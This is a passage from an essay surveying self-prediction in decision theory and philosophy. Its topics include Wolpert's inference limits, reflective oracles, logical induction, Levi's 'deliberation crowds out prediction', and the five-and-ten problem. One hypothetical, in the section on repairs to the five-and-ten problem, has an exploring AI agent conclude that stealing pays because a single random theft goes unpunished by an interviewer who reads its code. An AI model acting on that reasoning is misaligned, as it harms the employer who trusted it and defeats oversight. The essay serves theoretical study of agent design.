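The share equals (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which rises towards 1/e, about 0.368, as n grows. *Every Mirror Has a Blind Spot* presents this figure as the expected share of situations in which an agent defeats every possible model of itself, however powerful the model. With three or more dishes, a response with no fixed point doesn't have to look rebellious. For example, a diner might order fish when told "soup", lamb when told "fish" and soup when told "lamb".

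The figure is for a response drawn at random from the nⁿ possible ones, all equally likely. *Every Mirror Has a Blind Spot* stresses that its result needs no assumption of independence. That is correct across different situations, since the expected number of contrarian situations is the sum of their separate probabilities even if the situations are related. But within one situation, the calculation treats the diner's reaction to each prediction as a separate draw from the whole menu, so he has no lasting taste in food. Told "fish", he is equally likely to order any dish, and if his friend had predicted "soup" instead, he would have drawn again.

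Real diners have favourite dishes, and many of them would order the same thing whatever anyone predicted. If an agent ignores predictions in 99% of situations and defies them in the rest, its share is 1%, however many options it has. The summary of *Every Mirror Has a Blind Spot* also describes a gap of at least 1/4 as a property of the system alone, which can't be true of every system because the agent that always goes left has no gap. The figure is an average over imaginary agents. It helps correct the idea that contrarian responses are rare among the logical possibilities, but an estimate for people or machines would have to come from observing how they respond.

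When options vary continuously, a prediction can be correct even if the agent reacts against it. Suppose a driver hears a prediction that she will drive at x kilometres an hour, where x is between 0 and 100, and responds by driving at 100 − x. If the prediction is 50, she drives at 50, so 50 is a fixed point. Brouwer's theorem says that a fixed point always exists when the response is continuous and the options form a suitable range, such as an interval that includes its endpoints. If the response is not continuous, a fixed point may not exist. For example, a driver who does 100 when told anything below 50, and 0 when told 50 or more, has no fixed point.

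The fixed point can also be hard to find. According to *Every Mirror Has a Blind Spot*, computing it is PPAD-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in a class where a solution always exists but may take impractically long to find. When the prediction is a single quantity, such as speed, repeatedly halving the interval finds the fixed point quickly. The problem becomes hard when a prediction has many parts that affect one another.

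### Devices that never make a mistake

In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) extends the diagonal argument from programs to any physical device that predicts, observes or remembers. He describes a device by two functions of the whole history of the universe. The *setup* includes the question the device has to answer, and the *conclusion* is its answer, yes or no. A device can *infer* a quantity if, for every possible value of that quantity, some setup guarantees a correct conclusion about whether the quantity has that value. The guarantee has to hold in every possible history in which the device has that setup.

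No device can infer its own conclusion. To do so, it would need a setup for each of two questions.

"Will your conclusion be yes?" is easy, because either conclusion is correct.

A device cannot correctly answer yes or no to the question "Will your conclusion be no?" If it concludes yes, it is wrong because its conclusion is not no. If it concludes no, it is also wrong, because its conclusion is no and the correct answer is therefore yes.

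The easy question corresponds to the follower and the impossible one to the contrarian. The impossible question can also be hard to recognize. Suppose the laws of physics are deterministic and a computer must display yes or no at noon. The states in which it displays yes lead to a certain set of states of the universe at midnight. If someone asks the computer whether the universe will be *outside* that set at midnight, the question seems to be about the distant future, but the right answer is yes exactly when the display shows no. Wolpert points out that the computer will fail even if its program already contains the correct answer.

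Wolpert also proves that two devices can't infer each other if they are distinguishable, meaning that any setup of one can occur together with any setup of the other. If they could infer each other, the first would have a setup in which its conclusion always matched the second's, and the second would have a setup in which its conclusion was always the opposite of the first's. Both setups could occur at once, and the two conclusions would then have to be the same and different. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) concludes from this that, in a larger group, at most one free device can predict all the others with guaranteed accuracy. A device is free if the setups of the others place no limit on its own.

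These results assume very little about physics. They don't depend on chaos or quantum mechanics, and they would apply even to a device more powerful than any computer. They do rely on a strict definition of success, under which a device fails to infer a quantity if it is wrong in one possible history out of a million. Wolpert accepts that the limits often don't matter, because people usually want a device to answer particular questions, and for any one quantity, there is a device that can infer it. An agent with a yes-or-no lamp could predict its own left or right turn infallibly, provided that the turn doesn't depend on the lamp in a way that makes the prediction false.

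### Rational or computable

A related argument concludes that a decision theory can be rational or computable, but not both. Suppose that a decision-making program, R, always finishes and is meant to choose the best available option in every decision problem that a program can describe. In one such problem, R must choose between two boxes, one of which contains £100. Before R chooses, a second program runs R on this same problem and puts the money in the box that R will not open. This second program finishes because R does. R therefore opens the empty box and fails to choose the best option. The same construction works against any other computable procedure.

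An uncomputable theory such as AIXI avoids this problem because no program that fills the boxes can run it. But the problem would return if whoever filled the boxes had the same uncomputable powers.

The argument assumes that a rational procedure chooses the best option in *every* computable problem, including problems designed around that procedure. It also assumes that R doesn't randomise. If R could toss a coin that the other program couldn't predict, it could expect to win £50 on average. It seems harsh to call R irrational for missing the £100, since whichever box it chose would have been empty. Another agent could find the money, but only because the program had put it in the box R wouldn't choose. The argument does prove that no computable procedure picks the winning option in every problem. That makes every computable procedure irrational if rationality means always picking the winning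 option, but not if it means doing as well as any agent could in the same position.

A version of this problem arises for beliefs even without an opponent. Standard Bayesian reasoning requires *logical omniscience*, which means assigning probability 1 to every logical consequence of what the agent believes. An agent that knows its own source code should therefore also know what it will do. Demski and Garrabrant explain that Gödel's first incompleteness theorem makes this standard unreachable for any program, because no computable way of assigning probabilities is consistent with a sufficiently rich logical theory. They add that if an agent starts with inconsistent probabilities and applies Bayes' rule whenever it proves something new, its beliefs can swing back and forth forever.

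### Reflective oracles

One way to restore a fixed point is to predict probabilities. In computer science, an *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions no program could answer, such as whether any given program will ever finish. An ordinary oracle doesn't help with self-prediction because it only answers questions about programs that can't consult it. Programs that can consult it are more powerful, and only a stronger oracle can answer questions about them.

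Fallenstein and colleagues avoid this hierarchy with a *reflective oracle*, which covers machines that consult the same oracle. A query consists of a machine M, which returns 0 or 1, and a probability p. The oracle follows these rules:

- if M returns 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle returns 1;
- if M returns 1 with probability less than p, the oracle returns 0;
- if the probability is exactly p, the oracle may return either at random.

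Suppose M is a contrarian that queries the oracle about itself with p = 1/2 and returns the opposite of the oracle's answer. If the oracle returns 1 with probability q, M returns 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were greater than 1/2, the oracle would have to return 1 every time, which would make 1 − q equal to 0, a contradiction. If 1 − q were less than 1/2, the oracle would have to return 0 every time, which would make 1 − q equal to 1, another contradiction. So 1 − q must be 1/2. In that case the oracle can randomise, and both it and M return 1 half the time.

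A more complicated contrarian might query the oracle twice and return 0 only if the oracle returned 1 both times. The oracle's answers are independent, so if it returns 1 with probability q, this machine returns 1 with probability 1 − q². The fixed point is still at probability 1/2, but the oracle now has to return 1 about 71% of the time, since 0.71² is about 1/2. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle exists that follows the rules for every machine of this kind. The contrarian has a fixed point here for the same reason as the driver who reacts against predictions of her speed, because a probability can take any value between 0 and 1.

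An agent can use the oracle to make decisions. In an example from *Reflective Oracles*, action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15. Suppose the agent gives these outcomes utilities of 1 and 0.75. It sets up a machine that returns 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1) / 2 = (0.75 − 1 + 1) / 2 = 0.375

where u(1) and u(0) are the utilities of the two actions. It then queries the oracle about that machine with p = 1/2. Since 0.375 is less than 1/2, the oracle returns 0, and the agent takes action 0 and gets $20. Here the agent could have done the sum itself. The oracle becomes useful when the value of an action depends on other agents who are consulting the oracle about this one.

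In Matching Pennies, for example, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. If each player could predict the other's exact choice, there would be a contradiction, because the loser would always want to switch. With a reflective oracle, each plays heads with probability 1/2. Fallenstein and colleagues show that agents using such an oracle always play a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. They see this as a foundation for game theory in which players are an ordinary part of the world.

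The contrarian's self-model is now correct, but it contains less information than the contrarian originally wanted. The contrarian can know that it will return 1 half the time without knowing what it will return on this occasion.

Nobody could run the oracle, either. Agents that use it need unlimited processing power and, as Demski and Garrabrant note, have to know every consequence of their beliefs. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (2026) makes the related point that reflective oracles change the model of computation, and that adding randomness to an ordinary program does not let it predict every opponent's next move exactly.

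Two results bring the oracle closer to something computable. Fallenstein and colleagues prove the first, which covers any finite set of queries in which the machines consult the oracle only about one another and only a limited number of times. A Nash equilibrium of a suitable game then gives the probabilities with which the oracle should answer. The original contrarian needs a game with only three players, but the number of players grows with the number of queries, and finding an equilibrium of a large game can be very slow.

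The second result extends the 2016 solution to the grain of truth problem, which used reflective oracles to let agents include one another in their hypotheses. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) covers agents with more than two possible actions and constructs *limit-computable* strategies. A program can compute such a strategy through a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer. Nothing indicates when it has settled, so an agent with a deadline would have to act on its latest guess. Some of these strategies approach a near-equilibrium even when the players don't know which game they are playing.

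### Logical induction

*Logical induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and others introduced in 2016, gives up exactness so that a program can run it. Demski and Garrabrant describe it as an early attempt to do for mathematical uncertainty what the learning method behind AIXI does for uncertainty about the world. A logical inductor gives each mathematical statement a price between 0 and 1, which serves as its probability, and revises the prices every day. A statement pays 1 if it turns out to be true and nothing if it turns out to be false.

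By the classical test, an agent's probabilities are consistent if nobody can offer it a set of bets on which it is sure to lose. A program can't pass that test for mathematics, because someone who has worked out more of the consequences can always find such bets. Logical induction treats probabilities as prices and weakens the test by considering only traders whose strategies a computer can calculate quickly. No such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A trader could do so if the prices had a persistent flaw that a fast program could spot, so any such flaw must disappear over time.

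The contrarian returns in the form of a statement about its own price:

S = "Today's price for S is below 1/2."

If the price is below 1/2, S is true and worth 1, so traders can profit by buying it. If the price is 1/2 or more, S is false and worth nothing, so they can profit by selling it. As the inductor prices a new version of S each day, these trades drive the price toward 1/2, until it is so close that traders can no longer profit from knowing which side it is on. The reflective oracle reached exactly 1/2 by definition, while the logical inductor approaches it through a calculation a computer can carry out.

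The same statement shows why the inductor can't trust itself exactly. An agent that trusts its own judgement should accept that, if its price for a statement is below 1/2, the statement is probably false. But if its price for S is below 1/2, S is certainly true. A logical inductor has an approximate form of self-trust instead. Roughly, its present price for a statement, conditional on its future price being above 0.9, is at least about 0.9. A price very near the threshold has to count as only partly above it, and the guarantee holds only in the long run. This blurring is harmless for most statements because their truth doesn't depend on the exact price, but the truth of S depends on price differences too small for any fast trader to exploit.

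## Does knowing what you will do stop you from deciding it?

An agent that always goes left can read a correct prediction that it will go left and still go left. But if it already knows which way it will go, it is unclear what is left for it to decide. The philosopher Isaac Levi thinks nothing is left, and his slogan for this view is "deliberation crowds out prediction."

The question arises only for agents whose self-predictions can come true. That excludes contrarians such as Bob in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), who is inclined to do the opposite of whatever he predicts. Most people are not like Bob. For example, someone offered a job she has wanted for years may know, before thinking it over, that she will accept.

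In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz separates a weak and a strong version of Levi's claim. On the weak version, a person who is making a choice cannot be certain that she will or won't take a given option. On the strong version, she cannot assign her options any probabilities, even ones short of certainty, such as 70%. Both versions concern only the choice she is making now. Levi allows her to predict next week's choices as she would predict anyone else's.

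### The betting argument

The strong version needs an argument, because people seem to make such estimates all the time. Levi and another philosopher, Wolfgang Spohn, argue from bets. Decision theorists have long measured how strongly a person believes something by the bets she would accept. Suppose a bet costs C and pays S if it wins. If she would be equally willing to buy or sell the bet at that price, her *betting rate* is C/S, and decision theorists take this to be her probability that the bet will win. For example, if the bet pays 200 and she would be equally willing to buy or sell it for 90, her probability is 0.45.

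Now suppose the bet is about Ana's own choice. She can have coffee, which is worth 10 to her, or tea, which is worth 6. Someone offers her a bet that costs 10 and pays 15 if she has tea. If she takes the bet and has tea, she gains 5 from the bet and 6 from the tea. That total of 11 is more than the coffee is worth, so she accepts. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 has the same ratio of price to prize, but it would bring her total only to 8, so she refuses and has coffee. Spohn concludes that people betting on their own acts respond to the size of the gain and not to the odds. No single ratio describes Ana's willingness to bet on tea, so she has no betting rate for it and therefore no probability.

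Levi's version uses a bet on the option she already prefers. Suppose the bet costs 5 and pays 5 if she has coffee.

| | Accept the bet | Refuse the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 10 − 5 + 5 = 10 | 10 |
| Tea | 6 − 5 = 1 | 6 |

At a price of 5, coffee with the bet is as good as coffee without it, and at any lower price it would be better. Ana controls what she drinks, so she risks nothing by accepting. She should be willing to pay 5, which gives her a betting rate of 1 and means she is certain that she will have coffee. By the weak version of the claim, an option she is certain not to take is not open to her, so tea was never open to her. The same reasoning would remove every inferior option from every choice, leaving principles of rational choice with nothing to reject. To avoid this result, Levi denies that Ana has probabilities for coffee and tea while she is choosing between them.

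Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, notes that the argument works only if probabilities are betting rates. Ana could coherently have some other kind of probability for her own choice, but he calls this "a useless epiphenomenon as far as deliberation is concerned", because she could not use it to work out what her options are worth.

### Replies from Rabinowicz and Joyce

Rabinowicz notices that Spohn's argument assumes that once Ana has bet on having tea, she is certain she will have it. But the weak version forbids her to be certain about what she will choose.

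He objects to Levi that a person can be willing to accept a package without being willing to accept each part. A motorist behind a slow vehicle may want to change lanes and accelerate, but he won't want to accelerate if he doubts that he will change lanes. Similarly, if Ana thinks there is a 10% chance that she will have tea after all, paying 5 for a bet that returns 5 if she has coffee loses her 0.5 on average. Levi replies that this doubt doesn't belong in his example, because Ana chooses the drink and the bet together. If she is unsure whether she will have the coffee, she isn't treating it as something she controls.

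Rabinowicz accepts much of this but draws a different conclusion. A bet on an act gives the person a new reason to perform the act, so it changes the probability it was meant to measure. He takes this to show that probabilities are not always betting rates. The person would still have had a probability for the act before the bet was offered.

He also describes a bet that would not interfere. Ana agrees to either buy or sell a bet on coffee, and the other party chooses which. If P is her probability of having coffee, buying the bet is worth P × S − C to her and selling it is worth C − P × S. These are negatives of each other, so one is a loss unless both are zero. If Ana has no idea which side she will be on and judges the offer by its worst case, she will accept only when C/S = P. For a bet that pays 10, a price of 7 would reveal a probability of 0.7. The agreement gives her no reason to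 favour either drink, because she doesn't know which one would win her money. Rabinowicz admits that people are rarely this uncertain, so the method has little practical use, but it does connect Ana's probability for her own act to a possible bet.

Such probabilities have modest uses, which is enough to answer the remaining complaint, that they are useless because Ana will choose the drink she likes best however likely she is to choose it. Rabinowicz argues that she may have made the estimate yesterday, from evidence she still has, and that starting to deliberate gives her no reason to discard it. The estimate can also save her time, since she need not think hard about an unattractive option that she is unlikely to choose. And it can explain why people waver when leaning towards one option is evidence that another would be better.

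James Joyce, a philosopher who defends causal decision theory, also rejects the inference from bets. In *Levi on causal decision theory and the possibility of predicting one's own actions* (2002), he argues that Levi relies on a flawed model of how to measure belief. If wagers cannot reveal a person's probabilities for her own acts, those probabilities are hard to measure, but that doesn't make them incoherent.

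Joyce goes further than Rabinowicz in giving these beliefs a part in deciding. A belief about one's own decision can be evidence for itself, because holding it helps make it true. In Joyce's model, Ana becomes more confident that she will decide on coffee as coffee comes to look better, and she has decided once she is certain. While she deliberates, she may ignore any earlier evidence about what she is likely to do. But Joyce accepts that the probability that she will have coffee must not enter into her calculation of what coffee is worth.

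Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, think that Joyce and Levi disagree mainly about words. Joyce counts an intention as partly a belief about what one will do. Frank Ramsey, who founded the betting approach in the 1920s, kept the two separate, so that a person has evidence about her act only after she forms the intention. Liu and Price's reading seems fair to Joyce, whose deliberator ignores ordinary evidence about herself. But it doesn't answer Rabinowicz, because the estimate he defends rests on ordinary evidence, such as how often Ana has had coffee before. It also doesn't address the philosopher Alan Hájek's wider attack on the thesis in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), which rejects the arguments from betting and several others.

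### Baker's omniscient agent

A probability of 70% leaves some doubt about what Ana will do. In *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, Baker considers an agent with no doubts about anything and argues that no agent can be both omniscient and perfectly rational. The simplest form of the argument has three premises.

1. A perfectly rational agent who knows that she will do something cannot deliberate about whether to do it.
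2. Every perfectly rational agent can deliberate about something.
3. An omniscient agent knows, for every possible act, whether she will do it.

If all three are true, an omniscient agent has nothing left to deliberate about, so she can't be perfectly rational. Baker uses this argument against a theory in ethics, defended by Michael Smith and others, that a person has most reason to do whatever a perfectly rational, omniscient version of her would do or advise. If no such version of her is possible, the theory can't explain anyone's reasons.

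Baker adds two provisos to the first premise. The knowledge must come from something other than the agent's own deliberation, such as a brain scan, an oracle or the agent's past behaviour. A man who has decided to mow his lawn knows that he will mow it, but that knowledge doesn't undermine his deliberation because it came from it. The knowledge must also be certain. A writer who knows from experience that she won't finish a paper without a deadline can still sensibly think about finishing it, since this time she might. An omniscient agent meets both conditions because she has overwhelming evidence about her acts that doesn't depend on her deliberation, and she knows that any evidence against her beliefs is misleading.

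The first premise needs more support than the feeling that such deliberation would be pointless. Baker supports it by arguing that the omniscient agent would have to think like a fatalist. Suppose her complete knowledge of her brain makes her certain that she will mow the lawn.

1. She cannot rationally revise this certainty, and she cannot drop it at will.
2. She also knows that she will mow the lawn only if she decides to.
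3. A perfectly rational agent cannot decide to do one thing while remaining certain that she will do another.
4. She therefore cannot decide against mowing.
5. Without such a decision, only luck could prevent the mowing, and luck won't, because she will in fact mow.
6. The mowing is therefore inevitable for her.

One way to avoid the conclusion is to let her *bracket* her knowledge, that is, set it aside while she decides, as a teacher marking essays sets aside what she knows about her students' taste in music. Baker answers that it makes sense to bracket only what is irrelevant or misleading. Smith can't use that standard, because on his theory the right answer is whatever the ideal agent would choose taking all the facts into account.

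Another way is to settle for an adviser who is almost perfect. She might not know her own future acts, be unable to deliberate, or deliberate in defiance of what she knows. But advisers with these different flaws might disagree, and Baker sees no principled way to choose between them.

### Certain but not impervious

The weak point in Baker's argument is the inference from "she cannot decide against it" to "she cannot deliberate about it". Hieronymi's draft *Prediction and Decision* (2026) gives good reasons to resist this inference, although it does not discuss Baker.

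Hieronymi distinguishes asking whether I will do something from asking whether to do it. Evidence bears on whether I will do it, and the act's advantages and drawbacks bear on whether to do it. A prediction therefore can't replace a decision. Suppose neuroscientists put a chip in a volunteer's brain and tell him they will make him take a walk at lunchtime. He may believe them completely, but the belief doesn't make him walk. For him to walk intentionally, they must also get him to decide to walk.

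She then separates outcomes that are certain from outcomes that are *impervious* to the agent's efforts, meaning that nothing the agent decides will affect them. A person with a genetic condition may have a 30% chance of developing a terminal illness, whatever she does. It would be unreasonable for her to try to decide this outcome, even though it is uncertain. A woman may be certain that she will marry her partner, but the wedding still depends on her decision, so it would be unreasonable for her to just wait for it to happen.

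A critic could object that this woman is certain only because she has already decided. Hieronymi answers with a case in which the certainty comes from someone else. A woman believes she will adopt a child because her best friend, whose judgement she trusts, has told her so. She hasn't decided yet, because the decision is complicated and she doesn't yet see the reasons as her friend expects her to. As she thinks it over and comes to see them that way, her trust in the prediction can only grow, and she never has to suspend that trust in order to decide.

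In a more fanciful case, a man pays the neuroscientists to make sure he decides to go for a walk every morning at 7:30. One cold morning he decides to stay on the couch, though he remains confident that the scientists will somehow change his mind. At 7:30 he decides to go for a walk after all. His earlier decision to stay home shows that he had not already decided to walk, and he seems able to keep his confidence in the scientists even as he makes the decision they predicted.

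Hieronymi therefore rejects Baker's first premise and the weak version of Levi's claim. Hieronymi could accept that the woman can't decide against adoption while she trusts her friend completely, but the adoption would still depend on the woman deciding in favour of it. A pupil who has seen the answer at the back of the book can still work through the sum. The woman has more need to work through her reasons, because her answer won't come true unless she works through them.

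Baker could reply that neither case meets his second proviso, because friends make mistakes and chips fail, which leaves some doubt. That is a fair point about the examples, but the woman is thinking about the child and her own life, not about the chance that her friend is wrong. If her thinking makes sense when she is 99.9999% sure of the outcome, it is hard to see why it would stop making sense at 100%.

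Baker's general conclusion therefore looks too strong. A perfectly rational agent never expects to choose badly, so what she predicts she will do always matches what she has reason to do, as it does in Hieronymi's cases. Baker's objection to Smith holds up better. On Smith's theory, the ideal agent's choice determines what there is most reason to do, so nothing independent of that choice could make the predicted act a good one.

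Predictions cause more trouble for people who expect to choose badly. Hieronymi discusses an example from Stephen White, who argues in *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) that people may sometimes use predictions about themselves in deciding. Pierre expects to give away a friend's secret sooner or later, so he gives it away now, when it will make him popular. That seems wrong, but the same prediction seems an acceptable reason if he reveals the secret now because letting it slip later would do the friend much more damage. White explains this by saying that people should not use their own expected failings to gain benefits that a better person would have to give up.

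### The five-and-ten problem

Pierre's prediction gives him an excuse. A self-prediction can also distort what an agent believes about its options, even when the agent has no bad motives and makes no reasoning mistakes. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with the *five-and-ten problem*, in which an agent that cares only about how much money it gets can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill.

The trouble begins with ordinary probabilities. To find the expected utility of taking the $5, the agent needs the probability of each outcome given that it takes the $5:

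P(outcome | take $5) = P(outcome and take $5) / P(take $5)

If the agent is certain that it will take the $10, both numbers on the right are zero. Since 0/0 is undefined, the agent cannot calculate what it would get by taking the $5. Here it takes the better bill anyway, but an agent certain that it will take the $5 likewise could not calculate what it would get by taking the $10.

A stranger result appears when the agent uses proofs. The world is a short program that pays the agent whatever bill it takes. The agent is another program, and it has the full text of both, thanks to the trick behind quines. It spends a long time looking for proofs of sentences of this form:

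"If the agent takes $5, it gets x, and if the agent takes $10, it gets y."

Here x and y can each be $0, $5 or $10. The agent takes the $5 if it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, and otherwise takes the $10. If it searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the $5, even though the world pays $10 for the $10 bill.

The reason is a *spurious proof*. Let Z be the sentence "If the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if the agent takes $10, it gets $0."

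1. Suppose that Z has a proof.
2. The agent will find the proof. Since $5 is more than $0, it will take the $5.
3. The world will pay it $5, so the first half of Z is true.
4. The agent will not take the $10. In logic, "if X, then Y" counts as true whenever X is false, so the second half of Z is true as well.
5. Z is therefore true if it has a proof.
6. The argument so far uses only logic and the text of the two programs, so the agent's proof system can prove "if Z has a proof, then Z is true".
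7. By *Löb's theorem*, a system that can prove "if Z has a proof, then Z is true" can also prove Z.
8. Z therefore has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.

Up to step 6, the argument describes only what would happen if Z had a proof. Löb's theorem (1955) lets us drop that condition. The theorem's proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If L has a proof, then Z is true."

Suppose that L has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can prove both L and "L has a proof", and from these it can prove Z. So if L has a proof, Z has one too. By step 6, if Z has a proof, Z is true. Therefore, if L has a proof, Z is true, which is L itself. The system has now proved L, so L has a proof, and Z follows.

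Every step of the agent's reasoning is valid, and Z is true. The agent does take the $5 and get $5. The second half of Z is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10, just as "if Ana had tea today, she turned into a cat" is true on a day when she had no tea. The fault is in the agent's design, which treats such a sentence as a prediction of what it would get by taking the $10. Thinking for longer won't help, because Z stays provable, and experience won't help either, because the agent never takes the $10. Unlike the mirror robot, which went wrong because it lacked a hypothesis about itself, this agent goes wrong even though it knows its own program perfectly.

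Demski and Garrabrant admit that they have rigged the example slightly, because a proof can only lead the agent to take the $5. A fairer agent would look for any proof of what both bills bring, starting with the shortest, and then take the better bill. It would take the $10, because the correct proof is very short. But suppose someone rewrites the world's program so that it pays the same amounts but is harder to analyse. The correct proof gets longer while the spurious ones hardly change, so the agent may find a spurious one first.

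People have no trouble taking the $10. Someone who knows that she will take it may believe something absurd about taking the $5, such as that she would have to be blind to do it. This does no harm, since she still sees that the $5 is worse. The formal agent's absurd belief does harm because it is about the $10, the better bill.

The agent has also broken Joyce's restriction, because it values the $10 at nothing on the grounds that it won't take it. The woman in Hieronymi's example believes that she will adopt the child, but she judges adoption by what it would be like, and her friend's prediction doesn't make the alternative look worse than it is. Knowing what you will choose is therefore much more dangerous when that knowledge affects how you value the options.

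### Three repairs and their costs

One repair is the *chicken rule*, under which an agent that proves it will take one bill takes the other. The name comes from the idea that the agent is playing chicken with the universe. A proof system that proves only truths can then never prove which bill the agent will take, since the agent would make the conclusion false. The spurious proof fails because it needs to establish that the agent takes the $5. In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Embedded Agency* (2018), Garrabrant says that this agent will eventually prove that taking the $5 yields $5 and taking the $10 yields $10.

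Garrabrant also points out a gap in the rule, which relies on the agent noticing everything that follows from what it has proved. An agent that doesn't might prove "I take $5, and 1 + 1 = 2" without proving "I take $5". The longer statement doesn't trigger the rule but is enough to complete the spurious proof. The rule is also alarming outside this example. An agent that proved it would not walk off a cliff would have to walk off it, so the agent is safe only if it never finds such a proof.

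A second repair is *epsilon-exploration*, in which the agent takes a random action with some small probability ε. If it takes the wrong bill 1% of the time, it earns $9.95 on average instead of $10, but it learns from experience what happens when it takes each bill. The agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore, or it might treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices.

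Exploration does more harm when a mistake is permanent. Garrabrant's example is an agent that explores by shutting itself off. Exploration can also mislead the agent. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. A single random theft may go unpunished, because the interviewer can't foresee it or regards it as a freak event. The agent might conclude from this that stealing is worthwhile. But if it made a policy of stealing, the interviewer would see that in the code and not hire it.

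The third repair is to keep the agent uncertain of its choice without making it act at random. If every option has a probability above zero, the agent never has to divide by zero. But the values it calculates may still lead it to choose badly. Suppose the left path is worth 5 and the right path is worth 10. The agent believes that it will go right only if a cosmic ray damages its circuits, and that the damage would lead to other mistakes that reduce the value by 100. It then values going right at 10 − 100 = −90 and always goes left. Its arithmetic is correct, because an agent that went right under those conditions would do badly, but the loss would come from the damage rather than the path.

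General doubt about the situation doesn't help either. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still find the usual spurious proof for the case where it does.

It helps if the agent has the text of the world's program but not of its own. It can still prove that taking $5 brings $5 and that taking $10 brings $10. It can't prove Z, because the second half of Z is true only if the agent doesn't take the $10, and it can't prove that without its own program. Its search finds no proof that favours the $5, so it takes the $10. The agent values both bills correctly because its self-model leaves out the process that makes the choice. In this respect it is like Alexei, the video game player who never looks at his own brain.

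Baker allowed people to set aside knowledge that would mislead them, provided that they have an independent standard for what counts as misleading. The five-and-ten problem has such a standard, because $10 is more than $5 whatever the agent chooses. Rabinowicz considered a mind in which one part makes predictions and another part chooses without access to them, and asked why anyone would need such a barrier if the predictions did no harm. In the five-and-ten problem, the barrier prevents harm that the predictions would otherwise cause.

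An agent that ignores proofs about its own choice can still be misled by proofs about a copy of itself. In Garrabrant's example, such an agent and a twin with the same program each choose between $5 and $10, and both get nothing if their choices differ. The agent can use Löb's theorem to prove that its twin takes the $5, and so that taking the $10 would bring it nothing. It can also prove that the twins always match, which would favour the $10. If it falls back on the $5 when its proofs conflict, both twins take the $5. An agent that didn't know its own program couldn't prove that its twin takes the $5, but it also wouldn't know that their choices will match.

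### When several predictions would each come true

An agent normally stops being uncertain about its choice when it decides. *On decision-prediction fixed points* suggests that an agent that models itself well enough to predict its next act has, in effect, decided on it. Sometimes several predictions would each come true if the agent believed them, and its real decision is then which one to believe.

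The essay uses the example of self-confidence. Someone who believes she can improve at something will practise and become competent, but if she believes she can't, she will stay incompetent because she won't practise. Each belief is a fixed point, justified once she holds it. Her evidence beforehand may not favour either, so the essay advises choosing the more productive one. Joyce's account of deliberation gives people a similar freedom to choose their beliefs, but only about what they are now deciding. Believing that she will practise this evening may be enough to make her do it, but she can't win a race just by believing she will.

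This freedom can be a problem for an agent that reasons by proof. By Löb's theorem, if such an agent can prove that a statement is true if provable, it will eventually prove the statement, whether or not the result is good for it. In the five-and-ten problem, a suitably designed agent could correctly predict either "I will take the $5" or "I will take the $10", but the spurious proof leads it to take the $5.

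A person can know exactly what he will do and still wish that he would do something else. The essay's commenters are therefore right to object to its claim that weakness of will should disappear in anyone who can predict themselves well enough. Hieronymi's Professor Procrastinate correctly predicts that he won't write a review he has good reason to write, and a better prediction would not get it written. A bet that makes it expensive to miss the deadline might help, or he could decline the invitation to write the review.

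An agent that can choose which prediction to make true still needs to know what would follow from each one, including those it will reject. The essay's author admits to having no idea how an agent should reason about such alternatives. If the agent compares them the way the five-and-ten agent compares the two bills, it too may prove that the best one would bring it nothing.

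## Can an agent act rationally without observing how it decides?

The agent in the five-and-ten problem takes the $10 when it doesn't have the text of its own program, so knowing less about itself can sometimes improve an agent's choice. Several philosophers argue, however, that a rational agent can't be entirely ignorant of its own mind. Their arguments are mostly about an agent's knowledge of what it believes and intends, and much less about its knowledge of how it decides.

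### Shoemaker's George

The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker called a person *self-blind* if he is as rational as anyone and understands what beliefs and desires are, but can discover his own only the way he discovers other people's, by watching behavior. *Self-Blindness and Self-Knowledge* (Parrott, 2017) follows Shoemaker's argument through the case of George, who is self-blind about his beliefs.

1. Suppose George has good evidence that it is raining, but his own behaviour suggests that he doesn't believe it. He seems to have grounds for saying, "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is raining."
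2. Because he is rational, he can see that this would be an absurd thing to say, so he doesn't say it.
3. If someone asks whether he believes it is raining, he can see that he should say yes exactly when he would say yes to "Is it raining?"
4. He also knows when to say "I believe my keys are in the office" as a guarded way of saying where his keys are.
5. George therefore reports his beliefs just as everyone else does, and nothing he does gives his blindness away.

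Shoemaker concludes that nobody could be like George, and that beliefs therefore can't be wholly separate from our awareness of them. A tree can exist without anyone who is able to see it. If beliefs were as separate from our awareness of them, a rational person could have beliefs without being aware of them, and George would be possible.

In step 3, George finds out what he believes by thinking about the weather. Similarly, someone who wants to know whether she believes there will be a third world war can consider whether there will be one. She learns what she believes this way, but not how she came to believe it. A catcher could use the same method to report that the ball will fall short while knowing nothing about the angle of gaze that guides him. Even if Shoemaker is right, a rational agent may be unable to observe its decision process.

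### Burge's juror

Tyler Burge's argument requires more. It concerns critical reasoning, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Problem with Critical Reasoning* defines as reasoning that requires awareness of one's reasons for a belief, to evaluate them. Gertler, in *Self-Knowledge and Rational Agency*, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows.

1. Rational agents have certain obligations, such as making their beliefs fit their evidence.
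2. Meeting some of these obligations requires them to reason critically about their own beliefs and intentions.
3. They can't do this unless they know those beliefs and intentions in some way other than by observing themselves.
4. If they have an obligation, they must be able to meet it.
5. Rational agents can therefore know their own beliefs and intentions without observing themselves.

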